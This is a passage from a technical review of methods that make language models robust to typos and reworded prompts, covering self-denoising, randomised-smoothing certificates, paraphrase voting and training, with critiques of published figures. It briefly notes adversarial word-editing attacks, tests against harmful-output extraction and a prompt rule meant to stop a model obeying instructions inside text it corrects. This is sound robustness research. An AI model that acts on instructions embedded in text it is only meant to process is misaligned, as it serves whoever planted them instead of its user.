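| CommonsenseQA, changed letters | 56.9% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| SingleEq, lookalike characters | 88.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| MultiArith, lookalike characters | 85.3% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, lookalike characters | 70.8% | 72.3% | 74.9% |

SingleEq and MultiArith are sets of arithmetic problems, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. The spell-checker improved accuracy in five of the six tests, sometimes by nearly as much as RoP, and reduced it in the other. Mu and colleagues attribute the reduction to the spell-checker's lack of context, which can lead it to replace an important word with an irrelevant one.

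RoP also benefits from its guidance prompt, so the table doesn't isolate the quality of the corrections. But the language model was clearly the better corrector in the first row, where the spell-checker did harm and RoP's correction stage alone reached 94.7%.

A spell-checker would probably be enough to repair the misspelt sentiment instruction, because "Evaluane" and "clahsify" are each one letter away from the intended word. It couldn't fix "Estimating the emotion" or "bee" for "be", because those words are all in the dictionary.

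### What repair costs

The extra computation depends mainly on how often the instruction changes. If a developer applies one instruction to the roughly 5,500 samples in QNLI, iterative self-denoising adds at most five model calls, or less than 0.1%, because every sample can use the same repaired instruction. The developer can also read the repair before using it, but could proofread the original instead, so automatic repair is more useful when instructions come from users or other software.

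If 5,500 users each send a different message, one round of correction doubles the number of calls. Each user also waits for the correction to finish before the model starts on the answer.

Mu and colleagues report that RoP used 1.74 to 3 times as many tokens as no defence, counting both the text the model received and the text it wrote. Those figures include the tokens used once to generate the two prompts, spread over only 254 questions. The last column of the table excludes these set-up tokens, using their breakdown of the totals.

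| Error | No defence | RoP with set-up | RoP without set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or shuffled letters | 628 | 1,493 | 795 |
| Lookalike characters | 603 | 1,440 | 760 |
| Words out of order | 579 | 1,378 | 733 |
| Words that sound alike | 588 | 1,760 | 1,136 |
| Irrelevant details | 848 | 1,474 | 806 |

Over a long run, the number of tokens used per question would approach the figure in the last column. For most errors, this is about a quarter more than with no defence. With irrelevant details, RoP eventually uses slightly fewer tokens than no defence, because the model writes much shorter answers once the question contains only what it needs. Token counts don't measure the extra waiting time, though, and tokens from a stronger correcting model may cost more.

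### When the repair is wrong

Some bad repairs are obvious. In both of Wang and colleagues' examples of Llama 2's corrections, the model kept the opening statement and dropped the question that followed. A program could catch many such cases by comparing the instruction's length before and after the repair.

A repair that reads fluently but changes the meaning is harder to catch. In one of the same examples, Mistral changed "Darwin's mechanism of natural selection" to "Darwin's theory of natural selection". This did no harm because the question was about where Darwin got the idea that the Earth is ancient, but it would have done harm in a question about the difference between a theory and a mechanism.

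Deleting text is particularly risky. When Mu and colleagues added irrelevant details to CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 74.8%. The RoP defence, which was supposed to remove those details, lowered it further to 70.8%, a larger drop than the details had caused. In a short question about everyday life, a detail that looks irrelevant may be needed to find the answer.

Repair can also damage text that is supposed to look wrong. In CoLA, for example, a model that corrected the whole message could make an ungrammatical sentence grammatical before judging it. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by repairing only the instruction. A chat system often receives the instruction and the sample in one message, so it would first have to separate them.

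Computer code raises a similar problem, since a variable name such as "usr_nm" looks like a typo but has to stay the same throughout a program. The correction prompt in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) therefore forbids changes to code, names of variables and functions, file paths, web addresses and numbers. It also instructs the model to make the smallest change when a passage is ambiguous. The prompt puts markers around the text to be corrected, which may reduce the risk that the model follows an instruction in that text instead of correcting it. These rules work only if the model obeys them, so it would be useful to have a program compare the protected parts before and after correction.

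### The case against repairing first

Yang and colleagues, who created NoisyPromptBench, argue that it is better to make the model itself tolerant of noise than to correct prompts in advance. They say that correction methods such as RoP make a system more expensive and more complicated to deploy. They also warn that errors can accumulate from one stage to the next until the answer no longer reflects what the user wanted, and that correction leaves the model as fragile as before.

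The extra computation is a strong objection to denoising user messages, but a weak one for a fixed instruction, which can be repaired once and reused. Self-denoising also avoids some of the complexity, since the same model can repair the instruction and do the task.

The warning about accumulated errors is more serious, because in self-denoising, re-pass and RoP the answering model receives only the corrected text and can't check it against the original. Self-denoising barely changed average accuracy on clean instructions, which is the best evidence against the warning, but that average covers 36 combinations of eighteen instructions and two models. A loss of 3.6 points in one combination would lower the average by only 0.1, so the result doesn't rule out an occasional bad repair. For whole questions, Mistral's loss of 3.8 points supports the warning, at least for weaker correctors.

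The last objection is true but doesn't count against using repair. Developers who build on someone else's model often can't retrain it, but they can always add a correction step. Yang and colleagues also compare their training method only with other training methods, so their experiments don't show that a noise-tolerant model does better than an ordinary model given a repaired instruction.

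## Smoothing: masking words and filling them in again

Self-denoising produces one rewritten instruction, so a bad repair affects every sample. Randomised smoothing instead uses many copies of a text. A program hides random words in each copy, the model labels each one, and the most common label becomes the result. If enough copies agree, the method also provides a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that changing a few words can't alter the result. However, researchers have applied smoothing mainly to samples, and when Agrawal and colleagues tried a related method on instructions, it lowered accuracy further.

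### Voting on masked copies

This kind of smoothing began with images. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) removed most of an image's pixels at random, classified what was left, and repeated this many times. An attacker who changes a few pixels can influence only the copies that keep at least one of them.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted the method to text as RanMASK, which replaces random words with a mask, a symbol that stands for a missing word. In one of their examples, an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". The defender doesn't know which words the attacker changed, so RanMASK masks two of the five at random in each copy.

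| Masked copy | Label |
|---|---|
| I ____ like ____ movie | Positive |
| I truly ____ this ____ | Negative |
| ____ truly like ____ movie | Positive |
| I ____ ____ this movie | Neutral |
| ____ truly like this ____ | Positive |

"Positive" wins with three votes out of five. The actual experiments used 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 5,000 to calculate the certificate.

The classifier has to work on text with missing words, so Zeng and colleagues trained theirs on masked text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids gaps by replacing random words with synonyms. Its certificate covers only synonym substitutions, and the defender has to know in advance which synonyms an attacker might use.

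### Filling the gaps

In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Alpaca had no special training on masked text, so they had it fill the gaps in each copy before labelling it. A year later, largely the same group extended the work in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), where they also tested the method against attempts to extract harmful output.

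The prompt for filling gaps includes worked examples, one of which completes "____ reassembled from ____ cutting-room ____ of any ____ daytime ____" as "apparently reassembled from the cutting-room floor of any given daytime soap". When 70% or more of the words are missing, the rest may not be enough to recover the meaning, so the method deletes the masks and labels the remaining text.

Filling in masked words is a different task from repairing a damaged instruction, although both methods are called self-denoising. In smoothing, the defender chooses which words to mask, so the model is shown where to make changes. The prompt includes no instruction to correct the other words, and an attacker's edit can remain in any copy that doesn't mask it. In instruction repair, the model has to find the damage itself, but it can use the damaged word as a clue. The smoothing experiments also applied attacks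 and masks only to the samples and left the task instruction clean.

### How the certificate works

Suppose a program masks the same positions in an original text and an altered one. If the masks cover every changed word, the two masked copies are identical and get the same label. Filling the gaps doesn't affect this, because the model sees only the masked copy. The votes can therefore differ only in copies where at least one changed word is still visible. If a text has L words, of which an attacker changes d and the program keeps k, the share of such copies is

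Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k) ÷ C(L, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The vote share for the winning label can fall by at most β × Δ, where β is a factor between 0 and 1. Levine and Feizi's proof uses β = 1. If p is the winning label's share of the vote on the original text, the label is certain to stay the same when

p − β × Δ > 0.5

Take a text of 20 words of which the program keeps six, and let β = 1. One changed word is visible in 6/20 of the copies, so Δ is 0.30 and p must be above 0.80. For two changed words, Δ is 1 − (14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.52. The winning label would then need more than 100% of the vote, so no 20-word text can pass. Keeping fewer words makes the condition easier to meet:

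| Words kept out of 20 | Vote share needed, one word changed | Vote share needed, two words changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 | Above 0.80 | Impossible |
| 4 | Above 0.70 | Above 0.87 |
| 2 | Above 0.60 | Above 0.69 |

But masking more words also makes the task harder. On AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics, Zeng and colleagues' classifier was 96.2% accurate with 40% of words masked and still 91.1% accurate with 90% masked. On the film reviews in SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 20% masked to 49.6% with 90% masked. Zeng and colleagues point out that a review's sentiment often depends on a few words, which heavy masking usually hides.

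They also use a smaller β, which makes texts easier to certify. β is the share of the original text's copies that get the winning label, counting only copies in which a changed position is visible, and they approximate it by p. In the 20-word example, this lowers the vote share needed for one changed word from 0.80 to about 0.71. But the approximation averages over random positions, and an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. If one word decides the label, nearly every copy that shows it may vote for that label, so β for that position could be close to 1, and using β = 1 is safer.

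### An apparent counting error

Zeng and colleagues report that they can certify more than half of the AG News articles against any change to five words, and more than half of the SST-2 reviews against any change to two. Both word counts appear to be one too high, because their published algorithm increases the number of changed words until a text fails the test, then returns that number instead of the last one at which the text passed.

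Their results fit this explanation. With 40% of words masked, a single changed word is left unmasked in about 60% of copies. Only 40% of the votes are safe from the attacker, so a typical article can't be certified against even one change, but their table gives a median of one word at this setting. If the same error affects the best results, the correct figures are four words for AG News and one for SST-2. *MaskPure* (2024) follows a similar procedure and reports a median of one certified word with only 10% of words masked, which is impossible for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to Zeng and colleagues' algorithm for certification, so the certified accuracy they report may also be too high.

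### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single answer from the model. It also shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Because p is estimated from a random sample of copies, the certificate has a small chance of being mistaken, which Zeng and colleagues set at 5%.

A developer can use the certificate without knowing whether a text has been altered. If the text passes the test for one changed word, any original that differs from it by one word would have received the same label.

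The replacement can be any word. This helps with typos and odd synonyms, but it also allows "love" to be replaced with "hate", which should change the label of many reviews. A certificate that covers many words would therefore not be entirely desirable for sentiment tasks.

The certificate does not cover inserted or deleted words, because inserting or deleting a word shifts the position of every word that follows. *AdaptDel* (2025) addresses this by deleting random words instead of masking them, which gives certificates for edit distance.

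In principle, the same mathematics would work for a task instruction. Many of the instructions that Agrawal and colleagues tested have around 20 words, so the example above gives a fair idea of what a certificate could cover. It would cover an occasional typo, but not most perturbations found by search. For example, five of the first eight words had changed in the first damaged instruction in their repair prompt.

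### Results on Alpaca

Ji and colleagues attacked Alpaca with DeepWordBug and TextBugger, another program that edits text to mislead classifiers. The table gives accuracy on clean samples and under each attack.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| SST-2 | SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
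| SST-2 | Self-denoised smoothing | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News | None | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News | SAFER | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| AG News | Self-denoised smoothing | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

On AG News, self-denoised smoothing raised accuracy under DeepWordBug by 11.5 percentage points (19.7% in relative terms) and lowered clean accuracy by one point (1.2%). (The 2023 paper's text gives this result as SST-2, but its table agrees with the one above.) RanMASK, which leaves the gaps unfilled, barely helped against DeepWordBug and lowered clean accuracy by three to five points. This supports the idea that Alpaca had trouble with masked text.

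These results come from a single run on 200 samples per dataset, so small differences mean little. For example, the 1.5-point lead over SAFER on SST-2 under TextBugger amounts to three reviews. Alpaca dates from early 2023, and newer models may handle both the attacks and the masked words better.

It is also unclear why the method worked. In this test, all the smoothing methods masked only 5% of words, or about one word in a 20-word review. Most copies must still have contained most of the attacker's edits, so masking them probably wasn't the main benefit. The SST-2 prompt asked for a natural and coherent sentence, so Alpaca may have corrected some misspellings while filling the gaps.

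Voting may also have hindered the attack, because small changes in the classifier's scores are harder to detect when each copy casts a single vote. Zeng and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested their own classifier against TextFooler on AG News. Its accuracy was 55.1% when the copies voted, but 42.7% when the program averaged their scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) similarly concludes that the robustness of a random-masking model came largely from obstructing the attack. That benefit wouldn't apply to accidental typos, which don't come from a search for changes that fool the model.

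Self-denoised smoothing also had higher certified accuracy, which is the share of samples that are both classified correctly and covered by the certificate. With 5% of words changed, it beat RanMASK by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These gains must be relative, because the test used 100 samples and accuracy could change only in whole percentage points. But the best masking rates for these results were 70% on SST-2 and 80% on AG News, and the method deletes the masks at those rates, so the gains are evidence for deleting masks rather than filling them in.

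The certified results for smaller changes are less informative than they look. A typical SST-2 review has about 19 words, so 1% of it is less than one word, and a certificate for changes of that size covers no actual edit.

Certification took a lot of compute because it used 500 masked copies of each sample, which took 1,000 model calls to fill and label. If smoothing were applied to an instruction instead, the model could fill 500 masked copies once and reuse them, but it would still have to run all 500 on every sample. For the roughly 5,500 samples in QNLI, that is about 2.75 million calls, compared with about 5,500 for an instruction repaired in advance.

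### More recent certificates

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce this computation and avoid filling in words that change the meaning. A language model first removes the less important words from the text. A program then replaces random words with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group for the vote.

The certificate applies to the shortened text, so it doesn't cover an edit to the original that changes which words the model removes. A more basic problem is that Levine and Feizi's argument requires a masked copy to contain no trace of the word it hides. A synonym does contain a trace, because "love" and "hate" have different synonyms. *CluCERT* adds a factor for the stability of the replacements, but this factor is at most 1, so it can only leave the original bound unchanged or make it more permissive. It is hard to see how that accounts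 for the information a synonym gives about the hidden word.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee to make certification faster. They use a set of clean inputs to calibrate a faster test, so that on average no more than a chosen fraction of future inputs pass the test after an attack has changed their label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images using 2,000 model runs per image. With the permitted fraction set at 5%, the faster test certified 56.1% using 51 runs per image.

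An average guarantee may suit a service that receives many unrelated messages. It is less useful to a developer who applies one instruction to a batch of inputs, because if that instruction is among the exceptions, the whole batch is affected.

Random masking has also been applied to other tasks. For example, *RobustMask* (2025) uses it to certify models that rank documents. But none of these experiments certifies a reusable task instruction separately from its samples.

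### Perplexity smoothing

Agrawal and colleagues did apply a method inspired by smoothing to instructions. It uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, for example, the perplexity is 20. Typos and odd word choices usually raise it, so Agrawal and colleagues use low perplexity as a "proxy metric for the integrity of an instruction". Their method works as follows:

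1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the instruction's perplexity changes according to GPT-2, an older language model. Rank the words by this change, leaving out stop words and class labels.
2. Mask the highest-ranked word and have DistilRoBERTa, a small model trained to fill gaps, propose five replacements.
3. Keep the five versions of the instruction with the lowest perplexity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next word, up to a total of ten words, then use the version with the lowest perplexity as the repaired instruction.

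Despite its name, this method has no random masking, no vote and no certificate. It produces a single instruction, as self-denoising does.

Smoothing was the only defence in the experiment that did worse than no defence. The average PDR rose from 0.174 to 0.182 for word replacements and from 0.077 to 0.110 for misspellings. It rose for both models and all three datasets, with the largest rise on SST-2, from 0.134 to 0.172. Agrawal and colleagues call the method "completely ineffective" at reducing PDR but don't explain why, so the explanation that follows is inference.

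The most likely cause is that the most predictable instruction isn't necessarily the intended one. If the method masks "sentiment" in "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", "quality" and "length" both fit the gap, and GPT-2 may well assign them a higher probability than "sentiment". Either word would produce a fluent instruction for a different task. The method doesn't check whether the new instruction means the same as the old one.

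Masking also discards useful evidence about the original word, because DistilRoBERTa gets only a mask token in place of "clahsify". This could explain why the method did more harm with misspellings than with word replacements, where the substituted word is often a poor clue to the original.

The fixed limit of ten words probably made matters worse. The sentiment instruction has only five words that are neither stop words nor labels, so the method could replace all of them, including undamaged ones. This did little harm on clean instructions, where average accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.3%. The surrounding words there were correct, which would have helped DistilRoBERTa predict suitable replacements. In a damaged instruction, it has to predict them from words that may be wrong.

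## Paraphrasing and instruction ensembling

Some researchers replace a good instruction with paraphrases, which are different wordings with the same meaning, to test how much accuracy changes. Others use paraphrasing as a defence, having a model rewrite a noisy instruction in ordinary words before using it. The test results also matter for the defence, because a rewritten instruction is a new wording that may suit the model better or worse than the old one.

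Self-denoising tries to recover the original text, so a good repair changes only the damaged words, whereas rewriting tries only to keep the meaning and may also replace words that were fine. Given the damaged instruction "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative'", a denoiser should return the clean instruction, while a rewriter might return "Decide whether this text expresses a positive or a negative opinion". A developer can check the repair by looking at two words but has to read the whole paraphrase to see whether it still describes the same task.

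Rewriting could still have an advantage. Sun and colleagues found that models do better with phrasings from their training data, and a rewriter that tends to use common phrasing may move an odd instruction closer to those phrasings. *Brittlebench* found that GPT-4o's paraphrases did little harm to most models, which is consistent with this idea, although the paraphrased questions were clean.

### How much a new wording can change

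*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) is a large-scale study of reworded instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks. Ten of the tasks were simple language exercises from the LMENTRY benchmark, such as writing a word without a given letter, and fifteen were harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard. One of the researchers read every paraphrase and kept about 4,400. Up to 16 open models then did each task with each wording, on 100 randomly chosen samples. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date.

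In the human check, reviewers rejected 10% of the paraphrases for LMENTRY and about 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard, even though GPT-3.5 had started from clean instructions. Current models probably paraphrase more reliably, but a model that rewrites instructions as a defence has less information about the intended task when the instruction is damaged.

Even valid paraphrases could change accuracy a great deal. The table shows some of the largest differences on the task of writing a word without a given letter.

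| Model | Edit to the instruction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | "excludes" to "lacks" | 54% | 12% |
| Flan-T5 XL | "excludes" to "lacks" | 19% | 81% |
| Alpaca 13B | Full stop added | 4% | 42% |
| Flan-T5 XL | Full stop added | 77% | 54% |

Mizrahi and colleagues chose these pairs because the differences were large. The accuracies they list for this task are also all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that they had only one sample for each letter of the alphabet. But the averages over all pairs with the "excludes" edit show the same pattern, with Flan-T5 Large losing 28 points and Flan-T5 XL gaining 46. The same valid synonym therefore had opposite effects on two sizes of the same model family, so a rewriter can't follow a general rule about which words work best.

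The wording also affected which model looked best. Mizrahi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which equals 1 if every wording ranks the models in the same order and approaches 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. They also found pairs of wordings with negatively correlated rankings in 15 of the 25 tasks, but a task with 150 wordings has more than 11,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair is weak evidence about a typical one. When they repeated the analysis on 14 further tasks with the human-written instructions from Sun and colleagues, the rankings again depended on the wording.

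A smaller test with four OpenAI models compared the benchmark's own instructions with the average paraphrase. The original instruction did better in 72.5% of the 40 combinations of model and task, and by an average of 21 points for the oldest model, davinci. A rewriter that replaces a good instruction with an arbitrary paraphrase is therefore more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it.

The best paraphrase, however, usually beat the original. With the best wording for each task, text-davinci-002 scored above 90% on eight of the ten LMENTRY tasks. To avoid testing every paraphrase on every sample, the researchers tried all of them on ten samples, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. A developer with some labelled samples could do the same once before deploying an instruction. Mizrahi and colleagues advise testing the chosen wording on new samples, since it may have scored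 highest by luck. This procedure helps to avoid a poor wording but does not protect against typos later introduced into the chosen one.

### Rewriting and voting on users' requests

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrasing as both a perturbation and a defence. They used whole user requests, which mix the task with its details. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. All the wordings were fluent and free of typos.

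GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's response was better. A score of 50 means the two models are equally good. For each request, Cao and colleagues recorded the original wording's score and the average, best and worst scores over all eleven wordings, then averaged each of these over the requests. Llama 2 70B averaged 29.2 over all wordings, 9.4 on each request's worst wording and 54.9 on its best.

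The worst wording differs from one request to the next, so the worst score does not correspond to any single style of writing. It also falls as more wordings are tried. For Llama 2 70B, it was 17.5 with three wordings, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with eleven, and it was still falling slowly. Some of the gap between best and worst probably comes from noise in the judge's scores, since the lowest of eleven noisy scores will be low even when the responses are equally good.

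Cao and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama 2 models:

- In self-refinement, the model rewrites the request in whatever way it thinks will produce a better response.
- In voting, the model uses all eleven wordings to write a single response.
- In consistency training, the researchers fine-tune the model so that its response to one wording becomes more like its response to another.

A majority vote wouldn't work here, because two free-text responses are almost never identical. The voting method instead averages probabilities as the model writes each token:

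P(next token) = average over the wordings of P(next token, given the wording and the response so far)

| Method | 7B, average | 7B, worst | 13B, average | 13B, worst | 70B, average | 70B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 5.4 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 29.2 | 9.4 |
| Self-refinement | 9.5 | 1.1 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Voting | 22.4 | 22.4 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Consistency training | 19.3 | 3.9 | 22.1 | 6.0 | 26.4 | 8.0 |

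Self-refinement roughly halved the average score of every model. The requests were already clear, so there was nothing to fix, and any change of meaning only did harm. The models were also poor at identifying which wordings would help them. When shown the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better response, Llama 2 70B chose correctly 58.9% of the time, while the two smaller Llama models and ChatGPT did no better than chance.

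Perplexity didn't identify good wordings either. For about 45% of requests, it had little or no correlation with a Llama model's score, and across all requests the correlation was positive about as often as negative. Low perplexity, the criterion in perplexity smoothing, therefore seems to be a poor way to choose even among fluent wordings.

The self-refinement result isn't strong evidence against self-denoising, which asks the model to recover the original text rather than improve the prompt. The requests were also undamaged, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting would have helped with typos. It does show that an open-ended request to improve a prompt can be harmful, at least with models of that generation.

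Voting raised Llama 2 70B's worst score by 22 points, mostly because it produces one response per request whichever wording the user chose, so its worst, average and best scores are the same. It is fairer to compare voting with the average score without a defence. Voting beat that average by 2.8 points for the 7B model and 2.2 for the 70B model but fell 6.7 points short for the 13B model. It also scored below the user's original wording for all three models, by 0.9 to 10.2 points. Cao and colleagues reasonably recommend voting when the worst case matters most, but a user who writes clearly would usually be better off without it. In practice, a model would also have to write the paraphrases itself, whereas people had checked the ones used here.

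Consistency training made scores slightly less variable but lowered the average for every model, and it improved the worst score only for the 13B model. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to their own responses, which could be worse than their original training data.

They also conclude that larger models aren't more robust, because the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13.3 for the 7B model to 15.6 for the 70B model. But a model that loses almost every comparison has scores near zero, which have little room to vary, and its scores can spread out as it improves. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report the opposite pattern across 132,000 prompt variants, with lower variance at higher average performance. The two findings are compatible if most of the scores in the later study were closer to the maximum, where they would also have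 little room to vary. In both cases, part of the relationship may come from the limits of the scoring scale rather than from the models.

### Five repairs and a vote

Agrawal and colleagues applied voting to damaged task instructions. Their method, instruction ensembling, has three steps:

1. The model repairs the damaged instruction five times, using the same prompt and worked examples as in self-denoising.
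2. Each of the five repaired instructions is combined with every sample, and the model labels all five combinations.
3. The label with the most votes becomes the answer.

The repairs can differ because the model writes them at temperature 1, where temperature controls how random the output is. At this setting, the model samples each token according to its own probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 appears about one time in five. Self-denoising instead uses temperature 0, which is greedy decoding.

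The number of versions is odd to prevent a tie between each task's two possible labels. A tie can still occur if one version's answer is neither label, because the other four could split evenly.

This ensemble already contains self-denoising, so the experiment compares voting across five random repairs with using the single most probable repair. The ensemble needs five labelling calls per sample instead of one, or about 27,500 for QNLI, yet it recovered less of the lost accuracy than self-denoising did.

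### Why voting didn't raise accuracy

Voting can be very effective when the voters make independent mistakes. If each of five voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five voters are right. For p = 0.8, they are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to about 0.94.

| Accuracy of each voter | Accuracy of five independent voters |
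|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

On clean instructions, the models averaged 80.1% undefended and 80.0% with the ensemble, well below the 94% predicted for five independent voters. That prediction is approximate because the average combines tasks and models with different accuracies, but independent voters would still have produced a large improvement. The five versions must have made mostly the same mistakes.

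One reason is that the versions were probably almost identical. Agrawal and colleagues observe that none of their methods changes a clean instruction much. Five near-copies of an instruction will usually produce the same label, and then a vote among them adds nothing. We therefore can't tell from this result how well an ensemble of substantially different instructions would work.

Some samples are also hard under any wording. Suppose a model labels 75% of reviews correctly with every instruction and 15% incorrectly with every instruction, and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 10%. Each instruction scores 80% on average, and so does a vote among five of them. Voting helps only with samples the model gets right under most wordings but not all. If the model were right 80% of the time on those uncertain samples, voting would raise overall accuracy from 83% to about 84.4%. For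 samples it gets wrong under most wordings, voting makes the wrong answer more likely.

### Versions of one damaged instruction

A damaged instruction is another source of shared mistakes, because all five repairs start from the same text. If that text has "Estimating the emotion" where the original had "Evaluate the sentiment", the model must guess the original wording from the same evidence each time, so a mistake that is likely in one repair is likely in all five.

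Suppose the correct word is "sentiment", but in each repair the model gives it a probability of 30% and "emotion" 70%. A greedy repair always uses "emotion", whereas at least three of the ensemble's five sampled repairs use "sentiment" about 16% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, the greedy repair always uses "sentiment", but a majority of the sampled repairs use it only about 84% of the time. Sampling therefore occasionally corrects a likely mistake, but it also occasionally spoils a repair that would have been right. This example assumes that the wording determines the label, which won't be true of every sample.

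*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) proves that a majority vote among an odd number of models can't change if more than half of them give the same label and keep it under every permitted change to the input. With five models, this guarantee requires three to be unaffected. When the five votes come from repairs of a single damaged instruction, the same damage reaches all of them, so there may be no unaffected majority.

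Five separately written instructions would come closer to meeting the condition. If a typo gets into one of them, the other four are still clean and can determine the majority vote. This wouldn't help someone who receives a single damaged message, but a developer with a fixed task could prepare the instructions in advance. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this.

### Ensembles of separately written prompts

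Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested paraphrased prompts without typos. The study concerns social scientists' use of language models to label text. For each of two tasks, Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B then labelled the data with every prompt at temperature 0.

In one task, the models sorted 500 questions into six types according to the kind of answer they ask for, such as a number or a person. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question", and its worst began "If someone asks the following question". Both are natural ways to ask. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 61% to 90%, which doesn't match its results table.)

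Liu then combined prompts by majority vote and measured how often two such votes gave a question the same label. For GPT-4o mini, agreement rose from 71% with single prompts to nearly 90% with five prompts per vote and 95% with ten. Some of the increase may come from overlap, because two random groups of ten prompts from a pool of 20 share five prompts on average and would tend to agree even if voting did not cancel out any effects of wording.

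Liu reports that voting with ten prompts also raised average accuracy by about 9%, but warns that a vote can reinforce an error that most prompts share. This is a danger in the second task, where the models rated the truthfulness of 1,200 political claims on a six-level scale and exact accuracy was only about 30%. If most wordings lead to the same wrong rating, adding more of them makes that rating look more reliable.

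Liu concludes that wording matters less in tasks that depend on factual knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When a rating close to the correct one earned partial credit, scores hardly varied, with GPT-4o mini between 75.5% and 77.0%. But when only identical ratings counted as agreement, pairs of prompts agreed on just 46% to 71% of the claims. Liu cites the low standard deviation of these rates as a sign of stability, but it shows only that most pairs of prompts disagree about equally often.

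*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) combines eight prompt templates that differ in the role they give the model, the phrasing of the task and the required form of the answer. These templates differ from one another more than five samples of one repair do, so they are more likely to lead to different mistakes. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini rewrites a robot's instruction in 20 ways. Using more versions generally brought the robot model's confidence closer to its actual success rate. This helps people judge when to trust the robot, but it doesn't mean the robot succeeded more often.

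*TATRA* (2026) paraphrases the sample and keeps the task instruction fixed. For each sample, a model writes n paraphrases, then labels the original and every paraphrase in r separate runs. The final label is the majority vote over all (n + 1) × r answers. For example, four paraphrases and three runs would take 15 labelling calls per sample. An error in the instruction would be present in all 15 calls.

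### Methods tested on formatting

Formatting changes, such as different punctuation, leave the words of a prompt intact. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (*When Punctuation Matters*, 2025) compared methods for making models less sensitive to these changes, using eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 52 tasks. The methods include fine-tuning and techniques that change only the prompt. The researchers also tested whether the benefits carry over to other kinds of change in the data.

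A method that does well in this comparison may not do well with typos. Averaging over clean copies of an instruction in different formats can offset a model's poor performance on one format, because every copy contains the words that describe the task. But if the instruction contains "penalty" instead of "sentences", every copy has the same wrong word, however many formats the ensemble uses.

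## Training models to tolerate noisy instructions

Researchers have also tried to make models less sensitive to damaged instructions. Some methods train the model so that its internal activations or answers for a damaged instruction match those for the clean one. A simpler approach includes damaged instructions in ordinary instruction tuning. A tolerant model needs no repair step or vote, but these methods require access to change the model's weights or add to them.

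### Representation alignment

Agrawal and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Flan-T5 so that a perturbed instruction would produce nearly the same activations as the clean version. They used AdvMix, the pairs of clean and perturbed texts from which they also trained their repair models. Training on each pair works as follows:

1. The original model processes the clean text, and the software records the hidden state of every token at a middle layer.
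2. The same model processes the perturbed text with LoRA modules switched on, and the software records the hidden states at the same layer.
3. The software averages each set of hidden states over its tokens.
4. Training adjusts the LoRA modules to bring the two averages closer together.

If h(i) is the average for the clean text and h(i′) is the average for the perturbed one, training reduces the cosine distance

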